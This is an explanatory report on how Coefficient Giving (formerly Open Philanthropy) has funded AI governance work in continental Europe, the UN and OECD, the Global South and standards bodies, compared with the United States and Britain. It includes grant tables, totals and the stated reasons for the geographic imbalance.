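# Philanthropic funding gaps in AI governance outside the United States

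## Who pays for AI governance work, and what does "thinly funded" mean?

AI governance means the laws, policies, norms and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Governments and companies do most of this work and pay for it from their own budgets. Think tanks, university centres, charities and campaign groups do the rest. Few of them earn money from sales, so many depend on grants from foundations and rich individuals. The largest philanthropic funder of work on catastrophic risks from AI is Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its AI governance money has gone to organisations in the United States and Britain. Much less has reached four other arenas where officials and experts make or apply AI rules: continental Europe, the UN and the OECD (a club of mostly rich democracies), the Global South,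 and the bodies that write technical standards. Whether an arena is short of money also depends on what the work there costs and who else pays for it.

### What a grant buys

Research is the most familiar kind of work that funders pay for. Applicants to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026, could propose work on subjects as varied as liability law, agreements between states, and security for model weights (the files that make up a trained AI system). Funders also pay for fellowships, courses and mentoring that bring people into policy jobs. BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI safety with Open Philanthropy's support, has taught more than 4,500 people. Some of them now work at the United Nations, the UK's AI Safety Institute and major AI companies, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*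 (2025). Advocacy also costs money, because people have to draft amendments, meet legislators and answer consultations, often at short notice.

Less visibly, grants also pay for charities to take part in official processes. Expert groups and drafting committees may be open to charities in principle, but a charity has to raise the money for a salary before it can send someone, while a company can send existing staff. The European Disability Forum has a full-time AI policy officer thanks to a grant from the European AI & Society Fund, which pools foundation money for civil society groups.

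Some grants produce work that public bodies use directly. Open Philanthropy supported Percy Liang at Stanford University to build Cybench, a set of hacking tasks for AI models, and national AI safety institutes adopted it to test models before release.

*Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, an Open Philanthropy post from around the end of 2020, takes its model case from nuclear security. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on what might happen to its nuclear weapons. Ash Carter, who co-wrote the resulting report, briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar on it. Later that year the senators introduced a bill, which Carter helped draft, that put hundreds of millions of dollars into dismantling and securing the arsenal. According to a footnote in the post, however, the senators and their aides were already working on a similar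 scheme when Carter came to see them, so the foundations may have only improved a law that would have been introduced anyway. Because results are this hard to trace, any judgement about whether a field has enough money has to rest mainly on inputs, meaning who gave how much and for what.

### How Coefficient Giving works

Most of the money comes from one couple. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna give through a foundation called Good Ventures, which has no staff, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Coefficient Giving supplies what its *Who We Are* calls "outsourced foundation staff". The arrangement grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Open Philanthropy became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017).

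When Coefficient Giving announced its new name on 18 November 2025, it also turned each of its programme areas into a fund that other donors can pay into (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its staff already advise more than twenty donors on AI safety. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million over about two years, but this was mainly for global health, so the preferences of Tuna and Moskovitz still matter a great deal in AI governance.

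Tuna and Moskovitz can act on those preferences in two ways. Tuna chairs the board of Coefficient Giving LLC, which employs the grantmaking staff, and Moskovitz sits on it, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*. Good Ventures can also decline a recommendation. For example, it may not want to fund some conservative groups working on AI policy, in which case Coefficient Giving looks for another donor.

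Programme staff make the day-to-day choices. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the usual sequence, in which an investigator finds a possible recipient, talks to them and sends senior colleagues a short write-up. If those colleagues agree, an investigation follows that lasts one to three months and takes about twenty hours of the applicant's time. Leadership then approves or rejects the grant. The LLC generally doesn't pay the grant itself but recommends it to a body that can, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, an affiliated public charity, or a donor-advised fund (a charitable account whose holder advises on where the money goes) at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. More than 99.5 per cent of internally approved grants have been paid, so the internal decision is in practice final. Anyone adding up grants could count the same payment twice, because it can appear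 both in Coefficient Giving's database and in the accounts of the body that paid it.

Recipients abroad wait longer for their money. In 2024 the median time from formal approval to payment was 22 days for American nonprofits and 40 for foreign ones, and 50 days for American universities and 76 for foreign ones. American law requires extra checks on a foreign charity, and Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* warns that these commonly take 45 to 90 days and sometimes bring formal reporting duties. These requirements are a real nuisance for a charity with three employees, but they seem unlikely to explain much of a gap measured in millions.

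Grants also differ in how much freedom they give. General support lets the recipient spend the money on anything within its mission. A project grant pays for one defined piece of work, and the recipient has to return any leftover money or ask for more time. Coefficient Giving sets a higher bar for general support and typically reserves it for organisations with a record of success in the same area, so a young group in a city with no earlier grantees will tend to start with project money, if it gets funded at all. This matters because policy work is unpredictable. If a government publishes a surprise draft law, a group with a narrow project grant may have to ask its funder before changing its plans, whereas general support would let it respond immediately.

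Coefficient Giving's request for proposals on AI governance, a public invitation to apply, began with a form that took about an hour and was open to anyone in any country. Its preferences, however, favoured established applicants. Research applicants did better with an institution behind them, and first grants typically ran from $200,000 to $2 million a year, with smaller projects ideally going to other funders. When the round closed in January 2026, Coefficient Giving said it would put more staff time into finding and filling gaps itself. That may well produce better grants, but it leaves unknown groups in places like Warsaw or Nairobi with one fewer way to come to the funder's attention.

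Regranting means passing one funder's money through another organisation, which then chooses the recipients. The clearest example comes from global health. Coefficient Giving used to fund grants directly on GiveWell's advice, but for a new malaria programme it will give the money to GiveWell, which will make the grants itself (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*). Adding the two organisations' totals together would count the same dollars twice. Adding the European AI & Society Fund's awards to its member foundations' giving creates the same problem.

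### Two communities of donors

Coefficient Giving is one of several catastrophic-risk funders, which mainly aim to prevent disasters from advanced AI, such as people losing control of powerful systems or using them to make weapons. Others include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and runs its own funds. Coefficient Giving's predecessor, Open Philanthropy, described its aim in terms of "transformative AI", meaning software that would affect the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Coefficient Giving's request for proposals excluded governance work that was not likely to have major relevance to global catastrophe.

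Public-interest technology funders start from harms that people already suffer or can see coming: discrimination by automated systems, biometric surveillance, chatbots that encourage children to hurt themselves, and data centres that push up electricity bills. Grantees described in the European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* work on all of these. Few of these donors began with AI. The Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023) drew on interviews with 11 foundations and public information on 32 more, and found that few used the term "artificial intelligence" in their programmes or strategies. Most described their work as democracy and began funding AI work as part of it, often because one programme manager or trustee pushed for it.

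The two communities overlap more than their mission statements suggest. Open Philanthropy said it would fund work with a decent chance of improving the outcome of transformative AI, even if the grantee had no interest in that subject. Its early grants included one in 2016 to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Both communities want outsiders to be able to inspect what AI companies do. They differ on issues such as facial recognition in railway stations, which is central to one community but hard for the other to connect to a global catastrophe.

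The balance between them may shift soon. The AI company Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Many of the company's staff have ties to the catastrophic-risk camp.

### What the four arenas decide

In continental Europe, EU institutions and member states write and apply the AI Act, which covers systems ranging from hiring software to the most capable general-purpose models. At the UN and the OECD, governments negotiate principles, definitions and scientific assessments that are mostly non-binding but that national lawmakers often borrow. In the Global South, the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, governments decide how to regulate systems built mostly by foreign companies. Together, these countries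 hold a majority of votes in the UN General Assembly. In the standards bodies, expert committees settle technical details such as what counts as adequate testing. Once the European Commission cites one of the resulting European standards, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law.

### Three tests of "thinly funded"

The share test divides what a funder gave to one arena by what it gave to AI governance as a whole. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $7 billion since 2014, but that includes malaria nets and farm animal welfare, and any arena looks negligible beside it. A fairer base is the total for its AI governance team, which *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a Coefficient Giving hiring notice, puts at over $140 million in 2025. Even a governance total is imprecise, because one grant often pays for several kinds of work. When Open Philanthropy first listed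 its governance grants, it sorted them into three bands by the portion that supported governance (under 35 per cent, 35 to 90, over 90) and called the estimates guesses. A low share is good evidence of a funder's priorities but weak evidence of need. If the total doubles while grants to Brussels stay level, Brussels's share halves even though no grant was cut.

The scale test compares total funding with the work to be done. It comes closest to what people usually mean by "underfunded", but it is the hardest test to apply because it requires an estimate of how much work there is, and the people who make such estimates are often raising money. In an appeal to donors, Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropy for climate change, at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about twenty times what AI safety and security received in 2024. The comparison shows that climate gets more, but it doesn't show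 how much AI work needs. Evidence from recipients is more useful. In a February 2023 survey, many grantees of the European AI & Society Fund said that without further grants they would have to sharply reduce or stop their AI work, and some could offer staff only short contracts. The survey was voluntary and covered only groups the Fund already supported, so it is better evidence of fragility than of the size of any shortfall.

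The cover test is whether anyone else pays for the same work. Coefficient Giving uses a version of it to choose causes, called "neglectedness", which it defines as the amount of philanthropic money a cause already attracts. For the four arenas, funders have to be counted by the work they pay for as well as by place. Ten foundations paying for privacy litigation in Berlin do not cover an analyst in the same office who studies safety tests for frontier models.

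Funders should also be counted separately only if they are independent of one another. Two-thirds of the European AI & Society Fund's grantees in 2023 also received money directly from at least one of the foundations behind the Fund, so a change of strategy at one foundation could reduce a group's funding both directly and through the Fund. In catastrophic-risk work, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* raised concerns about groupthink among donors and grantees who share a worldview. (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's primary funder.) A donor's identity can also affect how useful its money is. Coefficient Giving itself says that a group working on European policy benefits from having identifiably European funders, which a larger American grant cannot provide.

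An arena can fail one of these tests and pass another. Suppose, for illustration, that continental Europe had received 5 per cent of Coefficient Giving's governance money in 2025. That small share would come to about $7 million in a single year, whereas the European AI & Society Fund has awarded €13.6 million in roughly five. The Fund does well on share, since all of its grants go to groups in Europe. But those groups are spread across 27 countries, so the awards average about €100,000 per country per year, or one or two salaries. In standards work, even a tiny share of a large funder's budget might fill much of the gap, because a committee seat takes mostly one expert's time and travel.

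Funding for the Global South risks looking large enough when much of it is meant for something other than AI governance. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a Coefficient Giving call worth $10–30 million, a large sum for this field, on global health and wellbeing in an era of transformative AI, with particular attention to low- and middle-income countries. But the sample projects in Technion's *Coefficient Giving* (2026) concern how health donors should respond to AI, how to protect emerging economies from job disruption, and the clinical trial and regulatory systems that new treatments will need. The call is open to policy work, but a ministry's request for help drafting an AI law, or for the fare to send a delegate to Geneva, would not fit easily.

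## How much did Open Philanthropy spend on AI governance outside the United States?

Open Philanthropy's published grants for AI governance work in the four arenas total about $5.5 million, excluding one small grant from 2020. Including technical standards work by two organisations in Berkeley, California, raises the total to about $6.9 million. Both figures are probably too low, because some grants are unpublished and others served several places at once. By comparison, one British research centre received more than two and a half times the $5.5 million, and one American think tank received more than eighteen times that amount.

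### The grants up to 2020

Around the end of 2020, Open Philanthropy listed every grant it had made at least partly for its effect on AI governance. The list has 37 entries, dating from 2015 to 2020. Of these, 26 went to recipients based in the United States and nine to recipients based in Britain. Of the other two, one funded the World Economic Forum, which has its headquarters near Geneva, and one funded scholarships for individuals.

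Ten of the American entries are grants to policy research organisations, including four to the Center for a New American Security and three to the Wilson Center. Five are grants to universities, one each to MIT, Stanford, Yale, UCLA and George Mason. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that also makes grants, has four entries, and the research group AI Impacts has two. The consulting firms WestExec and RHGM, the AI company OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the researcher Andrew Lohn have one each.

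Of the nine British entries, five are for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, three for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and one for Oxford University. Seven of the nine are in the lowest of Open Philanthropy's three bands (under 35 per cent governance), so most of this money was not for governance. Of the twenty-two entries on the whole list that are in the top band (over 90 per cent), eighteen are American and two are British, so the early governance portfolio was more American than a simple count of recipients suggests.

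The World Economic Forum is an exception worth very little money. Open Philanthropy recommended up to $50,000 for one workshop, which the Forum's Global AI Council hosted and developed together with a centre at UC Berkeley. By contrast, the Wilson Center received $496,540 for a single extension of its AI policy seminars, according to Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series (June 2020)*, and the stated aim was to inform decisions in Washington. UCLA's law school received $1,536,222, mainly to hire two fellows for three years, according to Longterm Wiki's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*. (Longterm Wiki is a website that copies funders' grant records.)

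The scholarships are harder to assign to a country. Longterm Wiki's *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers — Scholarship Support* describes flexible support for people exploring careers in AI policy but doesn't name their countries. Some recipients may have been European, or may have gone on to work in Brussels or Geneva.

The American lead is even larger in dollars. One of the 37 entries is the founding grant to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. It was worth $55 million over five years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021. That summer it gave another $38.92 million over three years, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*.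 The three grants total $101.92 million.

### Later grants to the four arenas

Until mid-2025 Open Philanthropy wrote a short public page for most of its grants, and Good Ventures has pages for many of the same grants. Many of these pages list an amount but no date or duration, though a later page sometimes mentions the month of the previous grant.

In continental Europe, most of the money went into training people for policy jobs. The Talos Network, which prepares people for careers in European AI policy, received what seems to have been its first grant in July 2024 and two more later. Open Philanthropy's *Talos Network — General Support* lists the amount of the first. Good Ventures' *Training for Good — Operating Costs and EU Tech Policy Fellowship* covers running costs and two rounds of a seven-month fellowship. Longterm Wiki's *University of Pavia — Law, Ethics, and AI Course Development*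 records a much smaller grant that paid an Italian professor to develop a course.

Three grants fall in the UN and OECD category. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva think tank, received general support. Longterm Wiki's *Longview Philanthropy — AI Policy Development at the OECD* lists a grant to Longview, which advises donors, for a joint project with the OECD on policies to reduce existential risk from AI. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, received money for an initiative on international cooperation. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for International Governance Innovation — Global AI Risks Initiative* gives the amount, and Longterm Wiki's entry of the same title gives the date.

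Only one grant covers the Global South, and only in part. Open Philanthropy's *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales — AI Policy Work* describes support for policy research and science diplomacy in both the EU and Latin America. A search of the published pages found no grants for AI policy work by African or Asian organisations. The search may have missed some, because Longterm Wiki lists 2,625 grants in all and a page that never names a region would be easy to overlook.

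The AI Standards Lab received one grant for work on AI standards and risk management frameworks. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at UC Berkeley received more, in two pairs of grants for related work, one from 2021 and one from 2024. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — AI Standards* and Longterm Wiki's *Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity — AI Standards (2021)* list the 2021 amounts. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* and *Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity* list the 2024 amounts.

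| Arena | Recipient | Date | Amount | Duration | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Europe | Talos Network | Probably July 2024 | $662,378 | Not given | Open Philanthropy |
| Continental Europe | Talos Network (two grants) | After July 2024 | $1,493,840 | Not given | Good Ventures |
| Continental Europe | Training for Good (two grants) | January 2025 | $461,069 | Two fellowship rounds | Good Ventures |
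| Continental Europe | University of Pavia | Not given | €22,000 ($23,245) | Not given | Longterm Wiki |
| UN and OECD | Simon Institute | Not given | $1,461,194 | Two years | Open Philanthropy |
| UN and OECD | Longview, for the OECD project | Not given | €720,000 ($770,076) | Not given | Longterm Wiki |
| UN and OECD | CIGI | July 2024 | $300,000 | Not given | Open Philanthropy |
| Global South and EU | Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales | Not given | $110,000 | Not given | Open Philanthropy |
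| Standards | AI Standards Lab | Not given | $200,000 | Not given | Good Ventures |
| Standards, at Berkeley | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | July 2021 | $300,000 | Not given | Good Ventures |
| Standards, at Berkeley | Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity | July 2021 | $25,000 | Not given | Longterm Wiki |
| Standards, at Berkeley | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | April 2022 | $210,000 | Not given | Open Philanthropy |
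| Standards, at Berkeley | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | February 2024 | $713,000 | Not given | Good Ventures |
| Standards, at Berkeley | Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity | February 2024 | $200,000 | Not given | Good Ventures |

Five entries make up most of the money outside Berkeley: the Simon Institute ($1,461,194), the OECD project ($770,076), CIGI ($300,000), the later Talos grants ($1,493,840) and Training for Good ($461,069). These total $4,486,179. The first Talos grant, the Observatorio, the AI Standards Lab and Pavia add $995,623, bringing the total to $5,481,802.

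Open Philanthropy spent $2,640,532 on continental Europe, $2,531,270 on the UN and OECD, $200,000 on standards, and $110,000 on Latin America and the EU together. The Berkeley grants add at least $1,448,000. They also included a 2022 payment to the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, but the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative's page doesn't list the amount.

The two Berkeley organisations received more than seven times as much for standards as the AI Standards Lab did. Whether their grants belong in the total depends on what the total is meant to measure. A grant for analysis in California can contribute to an international standard, but it doesn't pay for anyone to sit on a European committee.

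### How large is $5.5 million?

In 2025, Open Philanthropy gave the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, a two-year grant of $11,510,081, according to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*. That is more than twice the $5.5 million. The Simon Institute's grant also ran for two years, but the Geneva think tank received about $730,000 a year, compared with about $5.8 million a year for the American one.

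The American institute had received a smaller grant of $828,049 in April 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (April 2024)*. Support for an organisation can evidently grow very fast once Open Philanthropy decides to back it heavily. No recipient in the four arenas has a published grant of even $2 million.

CSET's founding grant to the Washington organisation averaged $11 million a year over five years. That annual amount was about twice the total the four arenas received from all the grants outside Berkeley.

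The $140 million or more that Coefficient Giving's AI governance team moved in 2025 is harder to compare with the grants in the table. Those grants run over several years and many have no date, so dividing one number by the other would not give a true share. The arenas received at most $4.5 million from these grants in 2025, leaving out Berkeley and the two grants from July 2024 and assuming that Open Philanthropy made every undated grant that year. (This is a different set of grants from the five above, which happen to add up to almost the same amount.) The real figure for these grants is probably lower, although the table may be missing grants from later in 2025.

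Other totals for 2025 cover different spending. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its causes, according to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, also from Coefficient Giving, reports $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of AI safety funders, counted about $400 million across 226 public grants in two of Coefficient Giving's funds. It isn't clear how far the $140 million for governance overlaps with either AI figure, so subtracting one from another would be of little use.

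Whichever base is right, it is growing quickly. By September 2026 Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion that year to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, and it had committed $352 million in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, is about 29 times the $5.5 million. None of the grants named in the update that gave these figures was for policy work in the four arenas, but the update was mostly about technical research, so this is weak evidence about the governance team. In the team's hiring notice, which is better evidence, Coefficient Giving described a portfolio of "U.S. and international policy research and advocacy" and advertised for specialists in American policy, China and information security. It advertised no specialist post for Europe, the UN or standards, although the generalists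 it was also hiring could work on any of them.

### The British comparison

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at Oxford, is the main British recipient of AI governance funding. Its 2020 grant was $450,000. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for the Governance of AI* lists a further $2,537,600 for fieldbuilding, $3 million in general support in 2023, $50,532 for a workshop, and $19,200 for a research assistant.

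Larger sums soon followed. Good Ventures lists $2.5 million to GovAI in October 2024, and Open Philanthropy's *GovAI — General Support (November 2024)* lists a separate grant of $400,000 over two years. Good Ventures also lists two grants in February 2025 totaling $2,995,207, and its *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* lists another $2.8 million. GovAI therefore received $8.7 million in about nine months, more than the four arenas received in all the later grants together, including Berkeley.

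These GovAI grants total $14,752,539. The true figure is higher, since Good Ventures also mentions support in May 2025 without giving the amount.

Open Philanthropy's British spending on AI governance also includes $636,000 over two years to the Tony Blair Institute for papers, roundtables and policy briefings, according to Good Ventures' *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change — AI Governance Initiatives*. This brings the British total to $15.4 million. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience received a larger grant, £4 million ($5.1 million) over three years, and Open Philanthropy offered to match up to £3 million more that the centre raised elsewhere. This grant is harder to classify because the centre works on extreme risks in general, and an unknown part of the money supported AI policy. Counting all of the £4 million would take the British total past $20 million.

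Open Philanthropy's budget for building the wider field also includes spending in Britain. Its *ERA — AI Fellowships (2025)* records £1,876,458 ($2.3 million) for two research fellowship programmes and a conference on technical AI governance. Fellowships like these may train future policy staff for Brussels or Geneva as well as London, but the grant records would not show this.

Britain therefore received much more than the four arenas, roughly $15 million compared with $5.5 million on the narrower count. It still received far less than the United States, where CSET's three grants alone were worth more than six times Britain's $15.4 million.

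### Where does a grant belong?

These comparisons depend on how each grant is classified. The simplest method is to use the recipient's address, but an organisation in one country often tries to influence decisions in another. The Carnegie Endowment in Washington received $443,732 over two years for research on international AI governance, according to Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2025)*. This grant is American by address, but it could be classified by subject with the UN and OECD, which would raise that category's total from $2.5 million to almost $3 million.

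General support is even harder to assign to a region, because nobody outside the organisation knows how it divided the money. GovAI has worked on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so some of its British grants paid for European work. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy covers standards and international governance, among other subjects. If it spent a fifth of its 2025 grant on international governance, that would be $2.3 million, nearly as much as the three UN and OECD grants combined.

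Grants made through intermediaries are harder to assign to a country. Good Ventures lists GovAI's 2020 grant as going through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, so a count by first recipient would treat it as American. The same count would place the OECD project in London, because its money went to Longview there. Researchers also move between countries. The early list includes a 2017 grant to Yale for the work of Allan Dafoe, who later led GovAI, and a 2018 grant to Oxford for his work.

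Counting grants by the recipient's location can also make a region look better funded than it is. Open Philanthropy recommended $484,000 to Langsikt, a Norwegian organisation, for work on aid policy, and €786,060 ($828,979) to the University of Jena in Germany to test how well AI agents solve chemistry problems. The $200,000 grant that Longterm Wiki lists as *Effective Altruism Foundation — European Policy Research and Advocacy (April 2022)* was for biosecurity, although its title could be read as covering AI policy. Including these three grants would add $1.5 million to the European total, though none of them paid for AI policy work.

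Funders can describe the same grant differently. Open Philanthropy's page for its Simon Institute grant called the institute a think tank that works on global catastrophic risks and promotes the agency of "present and future generations". Good Ventures' description of the grant called the institute a Geneva think tank working on international cooperation to govern frontier AI. Someone who read only the first description might reasonably have classified the grant as general work on catastrophic risk.

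Spending on the four arenas is probably best measured by each grant's stated purpose, and the table mostly follows this rule. The rule misses international work funded through general support to American and British groups. A deliberately generous estimate might assume that GovAI spent a fifth of its $14.8 million on the arenas and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy a fifth of its $11.5 million, though these fractions are invented for illustration. Adding those amounts, the Carnegie grant and all the Berkeley standards work to the $5.5 million gives about $12.6 million. That is more than double the narrow total, but only slightly more than the single 2025 grant to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

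Some grants outside the United States fall under neither Britain nor any of the four arenas. For example, Open Philanthropy recommended $20,000 to Australia's Gradient Institute to support an AI safety forum in 2024.

### What the records leave out

Coefficient Giving says that its databases contain "the vast majority" of its grants, but the exceptions may not be spread evenly. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* gave safety as one reason for keeping a grant private, since some grantees live under governments that have targeted people who run charitable projects. This would tend to hide work in authoritarian countries, including some in the Global South. Another reason was that publicity could help a grantee's political opponents prepare, which would tend to hide advocacy in both Washington and Brussels.

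The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* does not estimate Coefficient Giving's non-public AI safety grants, and nobody else seems to have published an estimate. But these grants would have to be large to change the conclusion. Even to match the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's 2025 grant, the four arenas together would need another $6 million in non-public grants, which is more than all the published grants outside Berkeley. That is possible, but it would be odd for a funder that publishes most of its grants to have left more than half of its spending in these places unpublished.

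Late publication is a more ordinary problem. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, entries usually appear within a few months, though staff sometimes wait for the grantee to announce the grant first. Coefficient Giving stopped writing summaries for most grants in mid-2025, so a newer grant may be just a line in a database, which makes it harder to tell whether general support to a think tank included work on the EU or the UN.

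Some entries also combine several grants, as with the later payments to Talos and the February 2025 payments to GovAI, so the number of grants is less reliable than the amount. Since 2023, most pages for grants to individuals have left out the recipient's name, so a grant to an independent researcher in Nairobi or São Paulo could be hard to identify. Some contracts may also be missing, because the funder publishes only some of those it uses for grant-like purposes such as commissioned research.

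Published figures for the same recipient don't always agree. CSET announced that Open Philanthropy was increasing its grant by $42 million, but Good Ventures lists the August 2021 grant at $38.92 million. The difference of about $3 million is minor for CSET but larger than the published total for any one of the four arenas.

Advice to other donors is the hardest part to trace. If a donor takes advice from Coefficient Giving's staff and pays a group in Brussels directly, the payment may never appear in Coefficient Giving's database, and the group may not know who suggested it. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that money from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled in 2025, but across all causes, not just AI.

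## Why did Open Philanthropy put less money into these arenas?

Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published how it divided its AI governance money between countries, but its staff have explained some of their reasons. They doubted whether regulation would help, thought American policy mattered most, believed that European groups needed European donors, and had too few people to investigate grants. Outsiders can also infer reasons that staff have not stressed, such as the legal work that foreign grants require, the political risk of funding advocacy abroad, and a habit of funding familiar people. The focus on American policy and the shortage of staff fit the grant records best.

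### Would regulation help or harm?

Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the AI governance grantmaking, gave the earliest of these reasons in the Open Philanthropy post that listed the grants up to 2020. He wrote that it was hard to know which "intermediate goals" would make transformative AI turn out better. These are goals a funder can work towards now, such as a new law, in the hope of a better outcome much later. For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or might increase it by favouring AI development in states with lower safety standards and a less cooperative approach. Speeding up AI development might make politics less of a fight over fixed resources, because growth would be faster, but it would also leave less time to prepare.

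Muehlhauser called this problem "sign uncertainty", meaning that a funder can't tell whether reaching a goal would do good or harm. He showed the effect with some arithmetic. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 60 per cent chance of achieving nothing and a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit. To find its expected value, multiply each outcome by its probability and add the results:

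(0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit.

Now suppose a different $1 million grant has the same 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit, but also a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm:

(0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 100) = 20 units, or $50,000 per unit.

The riskier grant is twice as likely to help as to harm, but each unit of expected benefit costs twice as much as it does with the safer grant. If the chance of harm rose to 30 per cent, a unit would cost $100,000, and at 40 per cent the grant would have no expected benefit.

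Open Philanthropy wanted its grants to achieve a minimum return per dollar, although Muehlhauser said staff were still working out what that minimum should be for this kind of work. A goal that seemed more likely to be good than bad could therefore still not be worth funding. Muehlhauser had encountered this problem more often in AI governance than in some other areas, such as technical AI alignment research.

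This is a good reason for caution about AI governance in general, but it doesn't favour the United States over Europe, since Muehlhauser named the two together. If anything, his worry about less careful states might apply more strongly to American rules, which could help Chinese developers catch up, than to European rules, which might mainly push work towards the United States.

Sign uncertainty explains the kind of work Open Philanthropy chose better than it explains the location. Open Philanthropy paid for research into which goals were worth pursuing, for scholarships and careers advice, and for better-informed advice to governments from groups like CSET and the Wilson Center. A funder can support all of these without deciding whether regulation is a good idea. Open Philanthropy could also have supported them in Brussels or Geneva.

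By April 2023 some of the doubt had lifted. *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023) listed policies that Muehlhauser thought would reduce existential risk on average, though he stressed that these were his own views and might change. They included licences for developing the most advanced models, independent testing, security requirements and incident reporting. Others still disagreed about whether such policies would help or harm. In a response that appears under a copy of the list, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that requiring security features on chips would drive a lot of activity underground.

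EU lawmakers were working on the AI Act at the time, and the final law has rules on testing, cybersecurity and incident reporting for the most capable models. Someone who favoured such rules in the US had little reason to think they would do harm in the EU. So from 2023 on, uncertainty about whether such rules would help or do harm is a weak explanation for low spending in Europe.

### The priority on American policy

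A footnote in Muehlhauser's 2023 list also contains a simpler reason. He called the United States plausibly the most important jurisdiction, because the leading companies are there, and noted that many other countries sometimes follow its lead. He thought many of his ideas would also be good policy elsewhere, but said he knew "much less about politics and policymaking in other countries".

He was also sceptical about new treaties and global institutions. He thought the world needed global regulation but had not yet seen a proposal that he expected to be both feasible and effective. He guessed that the United States should adopt a good policy first and then persuade other influential countries to join it, and he saw the American export controls on advanced chips from October 2022 as an example of this approach. On this view, money spent in 2023 would have achieved little at the UN but might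 eventually have changed policy in several countries if it went to work in Washington.

This reasoning predicts heavy spending on a think tank like CSET and light spending in Geneva, and the grant records show both. It explains less well why Britain received roughly $15 million. Britain has some importance because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but most of the early British grants went to just two organisations, the Future of Humanity Institute and 80,000 Hours.

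That pattern supports a common suspicion among outsiders that grantmakers mostly backed people they already knew. The effect may reinforce itself, since a funder with no grantees in a city will hear about fewer good candidates there and learn less about its politics. Open Philanthropy may also have preferred research to lobbying, as some suspect, but that doesn't explain the geography, because continental Europe has universities and think tanks that could have done the research.

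### European groups and European donors

In October 2025 Open Philanthropy's staff made a different argument in their appeal for more AI safety donors, now on the Coefficient Giving website. They said money is less interchangeable in policy work than in, say, delivering services, because who funds a group affects its influence. A right-of-centre group does better with right-of-centre donors, and a group working on European policy does better with identifiably European donors.

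Many of Open Philanthropy's best grantees also want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. Each dollar from another donor therefore lets a group accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures, which works as an implicit match. Open Philanthropy sometimes offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage this.

The scheme depends on other donors, so a shortage of local funding also limits American funding. Suppose a Brussels group needs €1 million a year, wants no more than half its income from Open Philanthropy, and can raise €150,000 from European donors. It can then accept at most €150,000 from Open Philanthropy, leaving it €700,000 short no matter how much Good Ventures is willing to give. If the group finds no European donors, it has to drop its limit, shrink its plans or not start.

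Some European donors fund AI policy, such as the foundations behind the European AI & Society Fund, but their priorities are different. A group that studies how people might lose control of advanced AI would find it hard to persuade them to fund its work.

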